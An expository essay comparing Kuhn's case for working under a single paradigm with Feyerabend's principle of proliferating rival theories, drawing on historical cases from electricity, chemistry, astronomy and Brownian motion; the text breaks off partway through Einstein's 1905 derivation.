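# Kuhn and Feyerabend on whether science needs one paradigm or several rivals

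## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend were philosophers of science who disagreed about how many theories a scientific field should work on at once. Kuhn (1922–1996), an American who took a doctorate in physics before turning to history, held that a mature science does best when its members share one framework and look for alternatives only in rare periods of trouble. Feyerabend (1924–1994), an Austrian who had studied under Karl Popper in London, thought that scientists should always develop rivals to the accepted theory, even when it is doing well. Philosophers call the two positions monism and pluralism. The argument began in Berkeley, California, around 1960. Popper and several of his colleagues soon joined it, including Imre Lakatos, who developed his own position.

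Kuhn and Feyerabend both assumed that accepted theories tend to fail somewhere in the end. They disagreed about whether a field finds these failures sooner by working on the accepted theory alone or by also developing rivals to it. Kuhn argued that concentrated work on one theory develops it in such detail that its failures become hard to overlook. Feyerabend argued that some failures do not look like failures until somebody has worked out a rival, so a field with only one theory may never notice them.

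### Kuhn's vocabulary

Most of the terms in the debate come from Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm is an achievement that a scientific community takes as its model, along with its concepts, standards and problems. Ptolemy's astronomy is an example. It put a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe and accounted for the planets' paths by combining circles, and astronomers worked for more than a thousand years at adjusting the circles to match the sky.

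Kuhn did not use the word "paradigm" consistently. Margaret Masterman, a computer scientist who admired his book, counted at least twenty-one senses of the word in her essay for *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave 1970). Kuhn conceded in the same volume that his treatment of the term was "badly confused". Popper took a paradigm to be a dominant theory, whereas Masterman thought its primary sense was a concrete piece of work that others can use as a device for solving puzzles, and that a field could have one before it had any theory.

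Kuhn called the time before a field has a paradigm its pre-paradigm period, when schools dispute the foundations of their subject and each keeps starting afresh. He thought chemistry and the study of electricity were in this state before the middle of the eighteenth century, and that many of the social sciences were in his own day.

Once a field has a paradigm, most of its members do normal science, which is research that solves puzzles within the paradigm without questioning it. One of Kuhn's examples in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* is the French physicist Coulomb, who built an apparatus to measure the attraction between electric charges and got the result that several of his contemporaries had predicted. Kuhn chose the word "puzzle" with crosswords and chess in mind. The solver assumes that a solution exists, and if he cannot find it, his colleagues blame him. In such work,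 Kuhn wrote, "it is the individual scientist rather than current theory which is tested".

An anomaly is a result that researchers did not expect from the accepted theory and cannot yet fit into it. Under Kepler's laws, each planet follows an ellipse around the Sun, but Saturn strayed from its ellipse whenever it passed Jupiter. Newton remarked that this puzzled astronomers. Every paradigm always has anomalies, so an anomaly by itself is no cause for alarm.

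Kuhn said a field is in crisis when its anomalies have made its members doubt the paradigm itself. He described the astronomy of the early sixteenth century as a scandal. Most astronomers still expected ordinary adjustments to Ptolemy's system to fix the problems, but a few, including Copernicus, had begun to suspect the whole approach. Kuhn mentioned signs of crisis, such as repeated failure by the ablest people in the field, but did not say how much anomaly it takes to cause one. John Watkins, a philosopher at the London School of Economics and a colleague of Popper's, objected that the notion therefore works only in hindsight, because once a field has changed its paradigm, a historian can always declare that the pressure on the old one must have become intolerable. Kuhn's criterion seems to me too easy to meet. This makes his claim that crises precede revolutions hard to test, since the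 revolution may be the only evidence of the crisis.

A scientific revolution replaces one paradigm with an incompatible one. Copernicus moved the Sun to the centre but kept much of the old universe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*, Kuhn held that the revolution Copernicus began ended only with Newton. Kuhn denied that revolutions simply add new knowledge to old.

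That denial rests on the hardest of the concepts, incommensurability. Two paradigms are incommensurable when their users lack a fully shared vocabulary in which to state the evidence and compare the two. Kuhn met the problem in the summer of 1947, when he was trying to understand Aristotle's *Physics*. The book seemed absurd when he read it with Newton's idea of motion in mind, because Aristotle's term covers changes of quality and size as well as changes of place. Once Kuhn adopted the assumptions of Aristotle's own time, the text made sense. Kuhn thought that such breakdowns of communication are partial and that patience can repair them, but he suspected that Feyerabend, who also used the term "incommensurability", thought them total. Popper thought the idea exaggerated a difficulty into an impossibility. He pointed out that many Hopi and Chinese people have mastered English, and that a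 physicist can show from Einstein's theory that Newton's is an excellent approximation.

### Why a failed prediction does not refute a theory by itself

Kuhn and Feyerabend both responded to Popper's account of science. Popper started from the fact that no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black swan would refute it. He concluded that scientists cannot prove their theories and can only try to refute them, and that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. A theory's empirical content is how much it rules out. The claim that all planets move in circles has more empirical content than the claim that all planets move in ellipses. A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so any observation that refuted the ellipse claim would also refute the circle claim, while an elongated elliptical orbit would refute only the circle claim.

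A theory T almost never implies an observation O by itself. To get from a theory to something a person can see, a scientist also needs auxiliary assumptions A, which include theories of how the instruments work and the supposition that nothing else is interfering. If T alone implied O, then T would be false whenever O turned out to be false. But when O follows only from T and A together, a false O shows only that T, A or both are false, and logic alone does not determine which.

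Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who also taught at the London School of Economics, made the point with an invented story. A physicist before Einstein's time uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered small planet, and the planet strays from it. He keeps Newton's laws and supposes that an unseen second planet is pulling the first off course. The second planet would be too faint for any existing telescope, so astronomers spend three years building a bigger one, but they find nothing. He then suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, but a satellite sent to look for the cloud does not find it. He suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, but a second satellite finds no field. Either he thinks of another explanation or, as Lakatos put it, the story is "buried in the dusty volumes of periodicals".

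At every step, a success would have counted as a triumph for Newton's theory, while a failure would have led the physicist to give up only the latest auxiliary assumption. The physicist can do this without being stupid or dishonest, because Newton's theory excludes a given path only if no other influence is at work anywhere, and nobody can observe the absence of every other influence. In a footnote, Lakatos added that scientists may return to the forgotten deviation and celebrate it as a crucial experiment if a later, different theory explains it. The observation would be the same, but scientists would now have a rival theory to compare with Newton's.

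Popper knew all this. He had written in the 1930s that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced" and that those who wait for one will never learn from experience. On Lakatos's reconstruction, Popper's remedy was for scientists to agree on which particular observation reports to accept, and then treat a theory that clashes with them as falsified. Popper also wanted scientists to defend a theory with some stubbornness, because those who give in to criticism too easily never discover what it can do. Kuhn complained that Popper ruled out conclusive disproof but offered no substitute for it and kept using the language of disproof. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had suggested at the start of the century that a theory falls when it has needed so many repairs that it loses its original simplicity, but Lakatos thought this left the verdict to taste.

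By the time of the dispute, none of the participants believed that an experiment could overthrow a theory by logic alone. They disagreed about what else could justify blaming the theory rather than an auxiliary assumption. Kuhn relied on the judgement of trained specialists who had repeatedly failed to solve puzzles they had every reason to expect to solve. Feyerabend thought that in many cases the justification came from comparing the theory with a rival.

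### How the quarrel arose

Kuhn moved to Berkeley in 1956, after Harvard refused him tenure. Feyerabend came as a visiting lecturer in 1958 and accepted a permanent post the following year, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*. In 1960 and 1961 the two discussed science at length, sometimes in the Café Old Europe, where Feyerabend recalled that their "friendly vehemence" amused the other customers. More than once, Kuhn interrupted what Feyerabend himself called a sermon to say that Feyerabend had misunderstood him, or that their views were closer than Feyerabend suggested.

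Kuhn also gave Feyerabend a draft of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, and Feyerabend responded with very long, undated letters. The philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene found four of them among the two men's papers after their deaths, dated them to between May 1961 and some time in 1962, and published them in 1995 and 2006. Chang (2024) examines them closely in *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*. Feyerabend's main charges were that Kuhn had a hidden preference for a single paradigm and was presenting an ideology as history. Chang points out that Feyerabend was still close to Popper at the time and appealed freely to universal rules of method. He took a different position in *Against Method* (1975), and many readers connect his name with the slogan "anything goes".

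*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* appeared in 1962, and Popper's London seminar discussed it at length the next year. Lakatos then helped to organise a colloquium at Bedford College in Regent's Park, which included a symposium on Kuhn's work on 13 July 1965. Kuhn, Feyerabend and Lakatos were to be the main speakers, but only Kuhn spoke. Feyerabend could not come, and Lakatos was too busy running the event to write his paper. Watkins replaced them at a few weeks' notice, reading Kuhn's paper in instalments as they arrived from across the Atlantic. Popper chaired the discussion.

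The most famous exchange between Kuhn and Feyerabend took place only in print. Feyerabend read an early version of his paper, "Consolations for the Specialist", at Popper's seminar in March 1967. He and Lakatos finished their papers in 1969, as Kuhn did his reply to all the critics, and *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* came out in 1970. Its editors described the book as a reconstruction and expansion of the 1965 London discussion and did not claim that it was a faithful report. It is therefore an unreliable record of what people said there, especially Feyerabend. Kuhn read the finished book as an example of incommensurability, in which he and his critics kept talking past each other.

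### Three questions that run together

Some of this misunderstanding has a simpler cause. The authors were arguing about how science works, how it should work, and how a field should divide its people and money, and they often switched between these questions without saying so.

Whether a mature field normally has one paradigm is a historical question. Kuhn said that it does. Popper replied that this fits astronomy fairly well but not the theory of matter, where theories of continuous matter, atomic theories and attempts to combine the two had competed since antiquity. If Popper is right about such cases, Kuhn's description is too general, but this does not settle whether those fields would have done better with a single theory.

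Feyerabend complained that he could never tell whether Kuhn was describing how science works or prescribing how it should work, and he suspected that Kuhn liked the ambiguity. Social scientists had told Feyerabend that they had learned from Kuhn how to make their field a science, which was to restrict criticism and keep only one comprehensive theory. Kuhn replied that his remarks should be read as both description and prescription. He argued that scientists' behaviour has functions essential to the growth of knowledge, so scientists who want knowledge to grow should behave that way unless some other behaviour would serve the same functions. The argument is fair, but it depends heavily on whether such an alternative exists. Even if work under one paradigm has exposed errors, only a comparison could show that work with rival theories would have exposed fewer, or exposed them later, and Kuhn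 assumes the result of that comparison. He did limit his advice to fields that already have a powerful theory. He told the social scientists that they had misread him, since no field can become mature by decree, and he thought the constant criticism Popper recommended was the best strategy available to fields that were not yet mature.

How a field should divide its people and money is a separate question, because good advice for a scientist may be bad policy for a field. A field can contain several rival theories even if each of its members works on only one and has no patience with the rest. Watkins said on Popper's behalf that dogged defence of a theory is healthy as long as other people remain free to attack it. Chang argues for a similar "tolerant pluralism", in which each school pursues its own approach as single-mindedly as Kuhn could wish but may not suppress the others. Somebody who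 accepts this can side with Kuhn about the individual and with Feyerabend about the field, but must still decide how many researchers the less promising theory ought to get. Kuhn touched on that problem in 1969. He wrote that when a field must choose between theories on uncertain evidence, it is useful that scientists judge differently, because this spreads the group's risk. In a footnote he considered the alternative of calculating a probability for each theory and assigning a matching share of the profession to it, and thought the idea absurd.

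## How work under one paradigm brings anomalies to light

Kuhn thought that research under a paradigm was an unusually effective way to overturn it, even though by his own account normal science does not look for new phenomena or theories. He gave an early version of his explanation in a 1959 talk, "The Essential Tension", at a University of Utah conference on identifying creative scientists. Psychologists who studied creativity tended to prize independence and open-mindedness. J. P. Guilford, for example, thought in 1950 that mass education discouraged creative personalities by stressing conformity, according to IAI's *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition*. Kuhn argued that in science the great novelties come from conventional training and tightly focused work.

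Kuhn developed the argument in "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", a paper written for an Oxford symposium in 1961 and published in 1963, and in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He argued that researchers learn from a shared achievement which problems are worth solving. Because they agree about foundations, they can spend years and a good deal of money on those problems. The work gives them exact expectations, so they notice small departures. When some departures resist every attempt to remove them, the field begins to lose confidence in its paradigm. Most of its members listen to alternatives only after that happens.

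### Electricity before and after Franklin

Kuhn's main evidence for the first two steps is the study of electricity in the eighteenth century. In *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of *Structure*, he wrote that in the first half of the century there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. One group took attraction and the production of electricity by friction as the basic phenomena. It explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had recently discovered. A much smaller group held that attraction and repulsion were equally basic, but had just as much trouble explaining conduction. Others thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors, and struggled to explain many attractions and repulsions.

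These people did real experiments and mostly read one another's work, and Kuhn did not deny that they were scientists. But he said that the joint output of the similar schools in optics before Newton was "something less than science". Writers who kept starting afresh could choose fairly freely which effects to explain. Without a theory, they also did not know which facts mattered. Seventeenth-century natural histories in the style of Francis Bacon put the heating of bodies by mixture next to the warmth of dung heaps, which was too complicated for any theory of the time to explain. Almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after the rod has attracted it. The writers thought the bounce was a mechanical effect, and electricians recognised it as electrical repulsion only later.

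Several people who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it. They held a glass vial of water in one hand and let the water touch a conductor that hung from an electrostatic generator. When they then touched the water with the other hand, they got a severe shock. These experiments led to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Its users had to learn that it needed a conducting coat on the outside as well as the inside (the experimenter's hand had been doing this job), and that the fluid was not really in the jar. Benjamin Franklin did many of the experiments that showed this, and his explanation of the jar was the best argument for his theory of electricity.

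Franklin's theory won over most of the next generation, although it never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids instead of one, but electricians soon decided that no experiment could decide between the two theories, and both camps carried on with the same research. Jean-Antoine Nollet, who had been the most influential electrician on the Continent, "lived to see himself the last of his Sect", apart from one disciple, by Franklin's account.

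Electricians recorded few new kinds of electrical phenomena in the half-century after 1740. But by the last third of the century, Cavendish, Coulomb and Volta had far more sensitive detectors of charge and the first reliable ways of measuring it. Kuhn gave two reasons for the improvement. Electricians no longer had to argue about foundations, and their confidence that they were on the right track made slow, demanding work seem worthwhile. He quoted Bacon's remark that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion".

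The history supports a weaker conclusion than the one Kuhn wanted. One of the rival schools produced the Leyden jar while the field had no consensus. Kuhn himself wrote that the fluid theory had done for its own followers what Franklin's theory later did for everybody. So commitment to a theory led to the discovery, and the rest of the field did not have to share it. The later progress is also hard to credit to consensus alone, because the electricians acquired a better theory at the same time. Kuhn admitted in the preface to *Structure* that his contrast between the periods before and after consensus was "much too schematic", since each of the early schools follows something much like a paradigm. He can still claim that agreement adds something to commitment, by ending the quarrels and giving researchers more confidence.

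### What agreement buys

A new paradigm has solved only a few problems, but scientists expect it to solve many more. Newton derived Kepler's laws from his theory of gravity and explained some of the Moon's irregularities, but he left most other applications to his successors. Kuhn divided such work into three kinds: measuring the facts that matter most under the paradigm, bringing its predictions and the measurements into closer agreement, and working out how it applies where that is still unclear.

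The gravitational constant shows why Kuhn thought this work depends on a paradigm. Newton's theory implies that two unit masses at unit distance attract each other with the same force everywhere in the universe. Newton did not need to know how strong that force was, and for a century after his *Principia* nobody built an apparatus that could measure it. Cavendish did so in the 1790s, and several outstanding experimenters later tried to improve on his value. Without Newton's theory, nobody would have had a reason to measure the constant or any assurance that it had a stable value.

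Coulomb's law of electrical force also came from knowing what to measure. Earlier experimenters had measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. By Coulomb's time, researchers believed that every particle of the electric fluid acts on every other at a distance. He therefore designed special equipment to measure the force between point charges, the only force he could safely assume to vary simply with distance. Kuhn concluded that people do not discover such laws by collecting measurements for their own sake.

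This step also depends on how scientists organise themselves. Kuhn's specialists share the same training and write short papers for one another that outsiders cannot follow. Andersen (2024), in *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science*, points out that the argument builds on assumptions that held for individuals working within isolated disciplines. A team drawn from several disciplines may not share one set of expectations that a result could violate.

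### Noticing that something has gone wrong

On 8 November 1895 the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen was studying cathode rays, the streams that cross an evacuated glass tube when a high voltage is applied to it. He had shielded his apparatus, so a screen coated with barium platinocyanide some distance away should not have glowed, but it did. Röntgen hardly left his laboratory for the next seven weeks. He found that the cause of the glow travelled in straight lines from the tube and cast shadows, and that a magnet could not deflect it. By the end of December he had convinced himself that the cause, now known as X-rays, was more like light than like cathode rays.

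Kuhn used Röntgen's discovery of X-rays to argue that scientists can be surprised by a result only if they know exactly what to expect. Röntgen saw that something was wrong when a screen glowed because he knew what his equipment should do, while a visitor to the laboratory would have had no reason to find the glow odd. "Anomaly appears only against the background provided by the paradigm," Kuhn wrote, and he inferred that a more precise and far-reaching paradigm is more sensitive to anomalies.

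But training alone was not enough, since at least one other investigator had seen the glow before Röntgen and discovered nothing. No accepted theory ruled out X-rays, and physicists already recognised infrared and ultraviolet radiation, yet Lord Kelvin at first pronounced the discovery an elaborate hoax. Kuhn traced the shock to laboratory practice. Many European laboratories used cathode-ray equipment, so physicists must have been producing X-rays for some time without knowing it, and they would have to repeat work they thought they had finished. They agreed less about theory. Some had not yet accepted Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, and there were several competing ideas about what cathode rays were. Röntgen's discovery is therefore good evidence for the value of shared expectations about instruments, but it does little to show that a field needs a single theory.

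Expectations about instruments can also hide a discovery. In the 1770s chemists tested the "goodness" of air by mixing two volumes of a gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shaking the mixture over water and measuring what was left. Ordinary air left one volume, and they expected from experience that any other gas would leave more. When Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier tested the gas now known as oxygen, about one volume remained, so they identified it as ordinary air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley used four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained. Kuhn said that relying on the standard test had amounted to assuming that no gas could behave as oxygen does. He still thought scientists should keep standard tests, because nobody could do research without them.

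Kuhn found the same pattern in a psychological experiment that Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman published in 1949. They showed playing cards to people very briefly and asked them to name each one. Some cards had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people almost always named these as normal cards without hesitating. At longer exposures they grew uneasy, and some said that the red six was the six of spades but that the black had a red border. Most eventually worked it out, and after two or three such cards had little trouble with the rest. But even at forty times the average exposure needed to recognise a normal card, people did not correctly identify more than a tenth of the wrongly coloured ones.

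Kuhn offered Bruner and Postman's playing-card experiment as a simple model of scientific discovery. It illustrates how expectations delay the recognition of anomalies better than how they help. In his account, Bruner and Postman did not compare people who knew playing cards with people who did not. Somebody who had never seen a pack might well have reported a red six of spades at once, but would not have known it was strange. The experiment does not show whether being unable to tell what is strange harms a field more than being slow to recognize it.

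### From a stubborn deviation to a crisis

Scientists leave most anomalies alone. Kuhn thought this sensible, because someone who stopped to examine every one would seldom get anything important done, and ordinary research eventually resolves most of them. He also thought scientists' resistance to change was useful, because it keeps small difficulties from distracting them and means that an anomaly that does overthrow the paradigm will have reached the core of what they know.

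Kuhn's best example of an anomaly that became more serious comes from chemistry. Chemists in the eighteenth century thought that burning bodies gave off a substance called phlogiston. Some Islamic chemists had known long before that certain metals gain weight when roasted, and in the seventeenth century several investigators concluded that a roasted metal takes up something from the air. Most chemists saw no need for this idea, because a reaction that changed a body's colour and texture might change its weight as well, and because wood and most other natural bodies lose weight when roasted. As chemists used the balance more and learned to keep the gases their reactions produced, they found more and more cases of weight gain. Newton's theory of gravity also persuaded them that more weight must mean more matter.

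Chemists who knew that metals gain weight when roasted tried to explain the gain without giving up phlogiston. They suggested that phlogiston might have negative weight, or that something else might enter the metal as the phlogiston left. Kuhn took the spread of such repairs as a symptom of crisis. By the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as there were chemists working on gases, and it was getting hard to say what the theory was. In 1772 Lavoisier deposited a sealed note with the French Academy recording his belief that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere, and he set out his oxygen theory from 1777 on. Rey, Hooke and Mayow had already suggested that bodies absorb air in burning, but had received little attention. Kuhn thought one reason was that their suggestions did not address any problem that chemists recognised.

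Kuhn compared a new paradigm to new machinery in a factory. Retooling is expensive, and a crisis shows that the time has come to do it. On this view, chemists were not foolish to pass over Hooke and Mayow, because the phlogiston theory was still solving their problems. But a reader may also see in the episode a drawback of waiting for a crisis, since the neglected idea was close to the one chemists accepted a century later. Feyerabend saw such delays in roughly this second way.

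In *The Response to Crisis*, the eighth chapter of *Structure*, Kuhn wrote that a crisis can end without a revolution if normal science solves the problem that caused it, or if the field sets the problem aside for a later generation with better tools. If a new candidate for paradigm appears, scientists compare it with the old paradigm and compare both with nature. Kuhn held that scientists never abandon a paradigm without accepting another, because doing so would mean they had stopped doing science.

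### The Moon and Mercury

One anomaly in Newton's astronomy shows how hard it can be to tell which anomalies matter. The Moon's orbit is slightly elongated, and its perigee, the point closest to the Earth, moves slowly around the Earth. Newton calculated this motion from the Sun's pull on the Moon and got roughly one and a half degrees in each revolution, about half the observed amount. The discrepancy lasted for some sixty years while Europe's best mathematical physicists worked on it. A few people suggested changing Newton's law that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Kuhn says that no one took these proposals very seriously, although the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut had made one of them himself in 1747. Around 1750 Clairaut showed that earlier calculations had dropped terms that seemed too small to matter. When he included them, Newton's law gave the right answer.

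Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, also moves. By 1859 astronomers had noticed that the pull of the other planets did not fully account for this movement. About 43 arcseconds a century, a little more than a hundredth of a degree, remained unexplained. An unseen planet seemed a likely cause, because astronomers had found Neptune in 1846 by supposing that one was disturbing Uranus. Some looked for another planet near the Sun but never found one. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the unexplained 43 arcseconds, and this time the fault lay in Newton's theory of gravity.

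Someone guessing beforehand which of these anomalies was the serious one would probably have chosen the Moon's. Newton's calculation had missed half of the effect, whereas Mercury's discrepancy was tiny. According to Kuhn, an anomaly can become pressing because it challenges a basic principle of the paradigm, gets in the way of a practical use, or lasts a long time. The Moon's anomaly met these criteria at least as well as Mercury's. It had led people to question the law of gravity, sailors wanted accurate tables of the Moon for finding their longitude, and both anomalies lasted about sixty years. Kuhn conceded that there is "probably no fully general answer" to the question of what makes an anomaly worth concentrated attention.

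The methods for calculating the Moon's motion were still new in the 1740s, so a mistake was quite possible. By 1859 the same kind of calculation had worked very well for other planets, which made a mistake about Mercury less likely. The auxiliary assumptions could still have been wrong, because there might have been unseen matter near the Sun or some other influence nobody had thought of. Newton's theory had also given the wrong speed for sound, and experiments on heat, done for a different purpose, eventually explained why. A physicist in 1880 could reasonably have expected a similar explanation for Mercury.

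The Mercury case supports the first half of Kuhn's mechanism. Nobody could have isolated so small a remainder without generations of work on Newton's theory, and Einstein could later use the figure. But the anomaly did not grow into a crisis. Kuhn himself wrote that it disappeared "after a crisis that it had had no role in creating". Astronomers working under one paradigm found and measured the deviation, but physicists learned what it meant only when they had a second theory to compare with the first.

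### Whether normal science is dogmatic

Kuhn's mechanism requires scientists to live with known failures for decades, and some of his critics thought only dogmatists would do so. Popper described the normal scientist as a victim of indoctrination who has learned a technique without asking why, and feared that such people would endanger science and even civilisation. Watkins compared Kuhn's scientific community to a religious one. Later philosophers were less alarmed but often described Kuhn's scientists in similar terms. K. Brad Wray, for instance, wrote in a 2021 book that for Kuhn scientists succeed because they uncritically accept the theory they learned as students.

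Schindler argues in *Normal Science* that Kuhn never held this view. The word "dogma" and its relatives occur only twice in *Structure*, once about ancient Greek science and once about theology. Kuhn did write that science students accept theories on the authority of teachers and textbooks, but Schindler points out that this remark is about students. They have to learn a great deal before they can judge a paradigm for themselves, and they may then keep it for good reasons.

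"The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" is the obvious evidence that Kuhn saw normal science as dogmatic, because he applied the word to it there. Schindler replies that Kuhn used the word only once in that sense, and meant deep commitment and the expectation that puzzles have solutions. Kuhn also seems to have regretted the word. He later refused to let anyone reprint the paper, and he agreed to come to the 1965 London colloquium only if the organisers dropped the title "Dogma and Revolution in the History of Science" from his session. But in his paper for that meeting, he described normal science as abandoning critical discourse. Schindler attributes this to Kuhn's wish to contrast his view with Popper's.

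Schindler also argues that scientists need not be dogmatic to behave as Kuhn described. A paradigm has solved problems that its competitors could not, which is evidence that it will solve more. Every theory has some discrepancies, so scientists who rejected theories for that reason would have no theories left. Dogmatic scientists would also have had no motive to look for weaknesses in their theories, yet astronomers kept looking for the yearly shift in the positions of the stars that Copernicus's system implies until they observed it in 1838, almost three centuries after he published.

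Schindler is persuasive about what Kuhn meant, though some of the evidence fits this reading poorly. *Structure* says that normal scientists are "often intolerant" of theories that others invent. Schindler fairly defends the individual scientist by answering that people who have used a theory successfully will naturally find proposals that contradict it far-fetched.

Schindler's case for keeping a paradigm is weaker for the field as a whole, because it assumes that no better theory is available, and under normal science hardly anyone is looking for one. The lack of a better theory, which Schindler uses to justify normal science, is therefore partly a result of normal science. A physicist of the 1880s had good reason to go on using Newton's theory, but it does not follow that every physicist should have done so. Rowbottom, in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, therefore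 looks for a resolution at the level of the group.

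## How a rival theory can reveal a hidden refutation: Brownian motion

In the letters to Kuhn that Chang examines, Feyerabend argued that a field with only one theory may lack both a better theory and the evidence that its own is wrong. He thought normal science uncovers only certain kinds of anomalies. In the second letter he listed three sources of crisis: nature may fail to fit the paradigm's categories, the paradigm may contradict a successful alternative, or the paradigm may be unclear in itself. Kuhn's account of how crises arise deals with the first. Feyerabend argued that if Kuhn valued revolutions, and therefore the crises that lead to them, he had no reason to welcome only the crises that grow out of normal science.

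### The principle and its versions

The principle of proliferation grew out of an attack on what Feyerabend later called the consistency condition, the rule that a new theory must agree with the accepted theories in the area they already cover. In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), Feyerabend pointed out that good theories break this rule. Galileo's law of fall makes the acceleration of a falling body constant, while Newton's theory implies that it decreases with height, by about three parts in a million over ten metres. Nobody in the seventeenth century could have detected this difference, so the observations that supported Galileo's law supported Newton's theory equally well. A physicist who applied the consistency condition would have had to reject Newton's theory only because Galileo's law came first.

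In his 1962 paper, Feyerabend also called on scientists to test general theories in sets of "partly overlapping, factually adequate, but mutually inconsistent theories". He held that empiricism requires such a set to the extent that it supplies tests nobody could carry out directly.

Feyerabend's best-known call for rival theories is in his 1965 "Reply to Criticism", where he told scientists to invent and elaborate theories that are inconsistent with the accepted point of view, even if that view is highly confirmed and generally accepted. Wanting rivals even to highly confirmed views separates him from Kuhn, who wanted alternatives once a paradigm was in crisis. By 1967 and 1968, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feyerabend was recommending that scientists construct and defend as many alternatives as possible, to maximise the chances of falsifying existing theories.

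*Against Method* goes further, with a "counterrule" that scientists should develop hypotheses that contradict well-established theories, well-established facts, or both. They may take these hypotheses from ancient myths or "the fantasies of cranks". Under Feyerabend's principle of tenacity, scientists should also improve a theory that is losing instead of dropping it. But he denied that he was replacing one set of rules with another, and compared himself to an undercover agent who plays the game of Reason to undercut its authority. Farrell (1998), in *Feyerabend's Epistemological Anarchism and Values-Based Rationality*, reads the book's arguments as a reductio ad absurdum, meant to show philosophers that their own rules lead to conclusions they cannot accept. On this reading, the argument for proliferation shows what empiricists are committed to if they want their theories to face as many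 tests as possible.

### The assumption Feyerabend denied

Feyerabend stated the case against him fairly. If a rival fits the known facts exactly as well as the accepted theory does, a working scientist may say that the field gains nothing by adopting it. People would have to learn a new formalism, rewrite the textbooks and reinterpret old experiments for a theory with no better support than the old one. On this view, only new facts improve matters, so scientists should spend their time collecting facts that bear on the theory they have.

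This reasoning works only if the facts that bear on a theory are available whether or not anyone considers alternatives to it. Feyerabend called this assumption the autonomy principle, and said that almost every account of testing relied on it without stating it. He thought it was false, partly because scientists' theories shape their observation reports. He also claimed, more specifically, that scientists cannot discover some of the facts that contradict a theory if they exclude its rivals.

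Kuhn's claim that scientists give up a paradigm only for another resembles Feyerabend's argument but applies at a later stage. Kline (1988), in *On the Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis*, wrote that nearly all recent philosophical work on testing assumed that theories are judged against competitors. But a field could know that a fact contradicts its theory and keep the theory for want of a better one. Feyerabend was concerned with the stage before the field knows of the contradiction.

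### A particle that ought to stop

Feyerabend took his main example, which concerns the second law of thermodynamics, from the physicist David Bohm, according to Sirtes and Oberheim in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*. Nineteenth-century physicists could state this law in terms of temperature, heat and work, without assuming anything about what matter is made of. Philosophers call that version phenomenological. One form of it, which goes back to Lord Kelvin, rules out any process whose only result is to take heat from a body at a single temperature and turn all of it into work. A device that did this would be a perpetual motion machine of the second kind. Without creating energy, it could power a ship across the Atlantic by cooling the surrounding water. The strict form of the law allows no exceptions, however small the body.

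In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that microscopic particles suspended in a liquid jiggle irregularly and do not stop. Observers could not distinguish this movement from the swimming of tiny living creatures until microscopes had achromatic lenses.

Friction turns the motion of a particle in water into heat. A particle one micrometre across, with about the density of water, would lose most of its speed within a tenth of a microsecond. Since the jiggling continues, something must keep pushing the particle. If the water has the same temperature throughout and nothing outside supplies energy, the energy must come from the heat of the water. The particle would then be working against friction with energy drawn from a body at a single temperature, which the strict second law forbids.

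The weak point is the auxiliary assumption that nothing outside supplies energy. Light, vibration or slight currents in the liquid might be moving the particle. Feyerabend argued that a direct refutation would therefore need two measurements. An experimenter would have to follow the particle's exact motion, to find the changes in its kinetic energy and the energy it spends overcoming friction. The experimenter would also have to measure temperature and heat flow in the liquid precisely enough to show that the liquid loses the same amount of energy. Feyerabend held that both measurements were experimentally impossible.

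These measurements are very difficult. The particle's average energy of motion is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and taking that much heat from a cubic millimetre of water would cool it by roughly a billionth of a billionth of a degree. The particle moves at several millimetres per second but travels only about the width of an atom before it changes course, so a microscope shows only the small net result of a huge number of movements. Marian Smoluchowski, who worked out a theory of the motion at about the same time as Einstein, wrote in 1912 that the imprecision of heat measurements made it "totally hopeless" to confirm such energy fluctuations. In the 1962 paper Feyerabend allowed that physicists might wait for a rare fluctuation large enough to measure, but nobody could repeat the observation, so they would have good reason to distrust it.

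*Against Method* attributes the difficulty to the structure of the world and its laws. That is too strong for the first measurement, because physicists at the University of Texas reported in 2010 that they had measured the instantaneous speed of a glass bead suspended in air by lasers. But nobody could have done anything similar in 1900, and the heat measurement is much harder.

### Einstein's way round the measurements

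In 1905 Einstein found an easily measured quantity that one theory of heat, the kinetic theory, could predict. On this theory, heat is the motion of molecules, and a particle suspended in a liquid jiggles because molecules strike it unevenly from different sides. Einstein was looking for facts that would establish the existence of atoms of a definite size, and he later recalled working out the motion "without knowing that observations concerning the Brownian motion were already long familiar".

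He imagined particles of radius a in a liquid of viscosity η, with a steady force K pushing each of them in the same direction. By Stokes's law for a small sphere in a liquid, the force moves each particle at a speed of K/(6πηa). If there are n particles in a unit of volume, the resulting current is nK/(6πηa). The particles become crowded at one end, and their random motion spreads them out again. This produces a current in the opposite direction equal to D times dn/dx, where D is the diffusion coefficient and dn/dx is the slope of the concentration. In equilibrium the two currents are equal:

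nK/(6πηa) = D dn/dx

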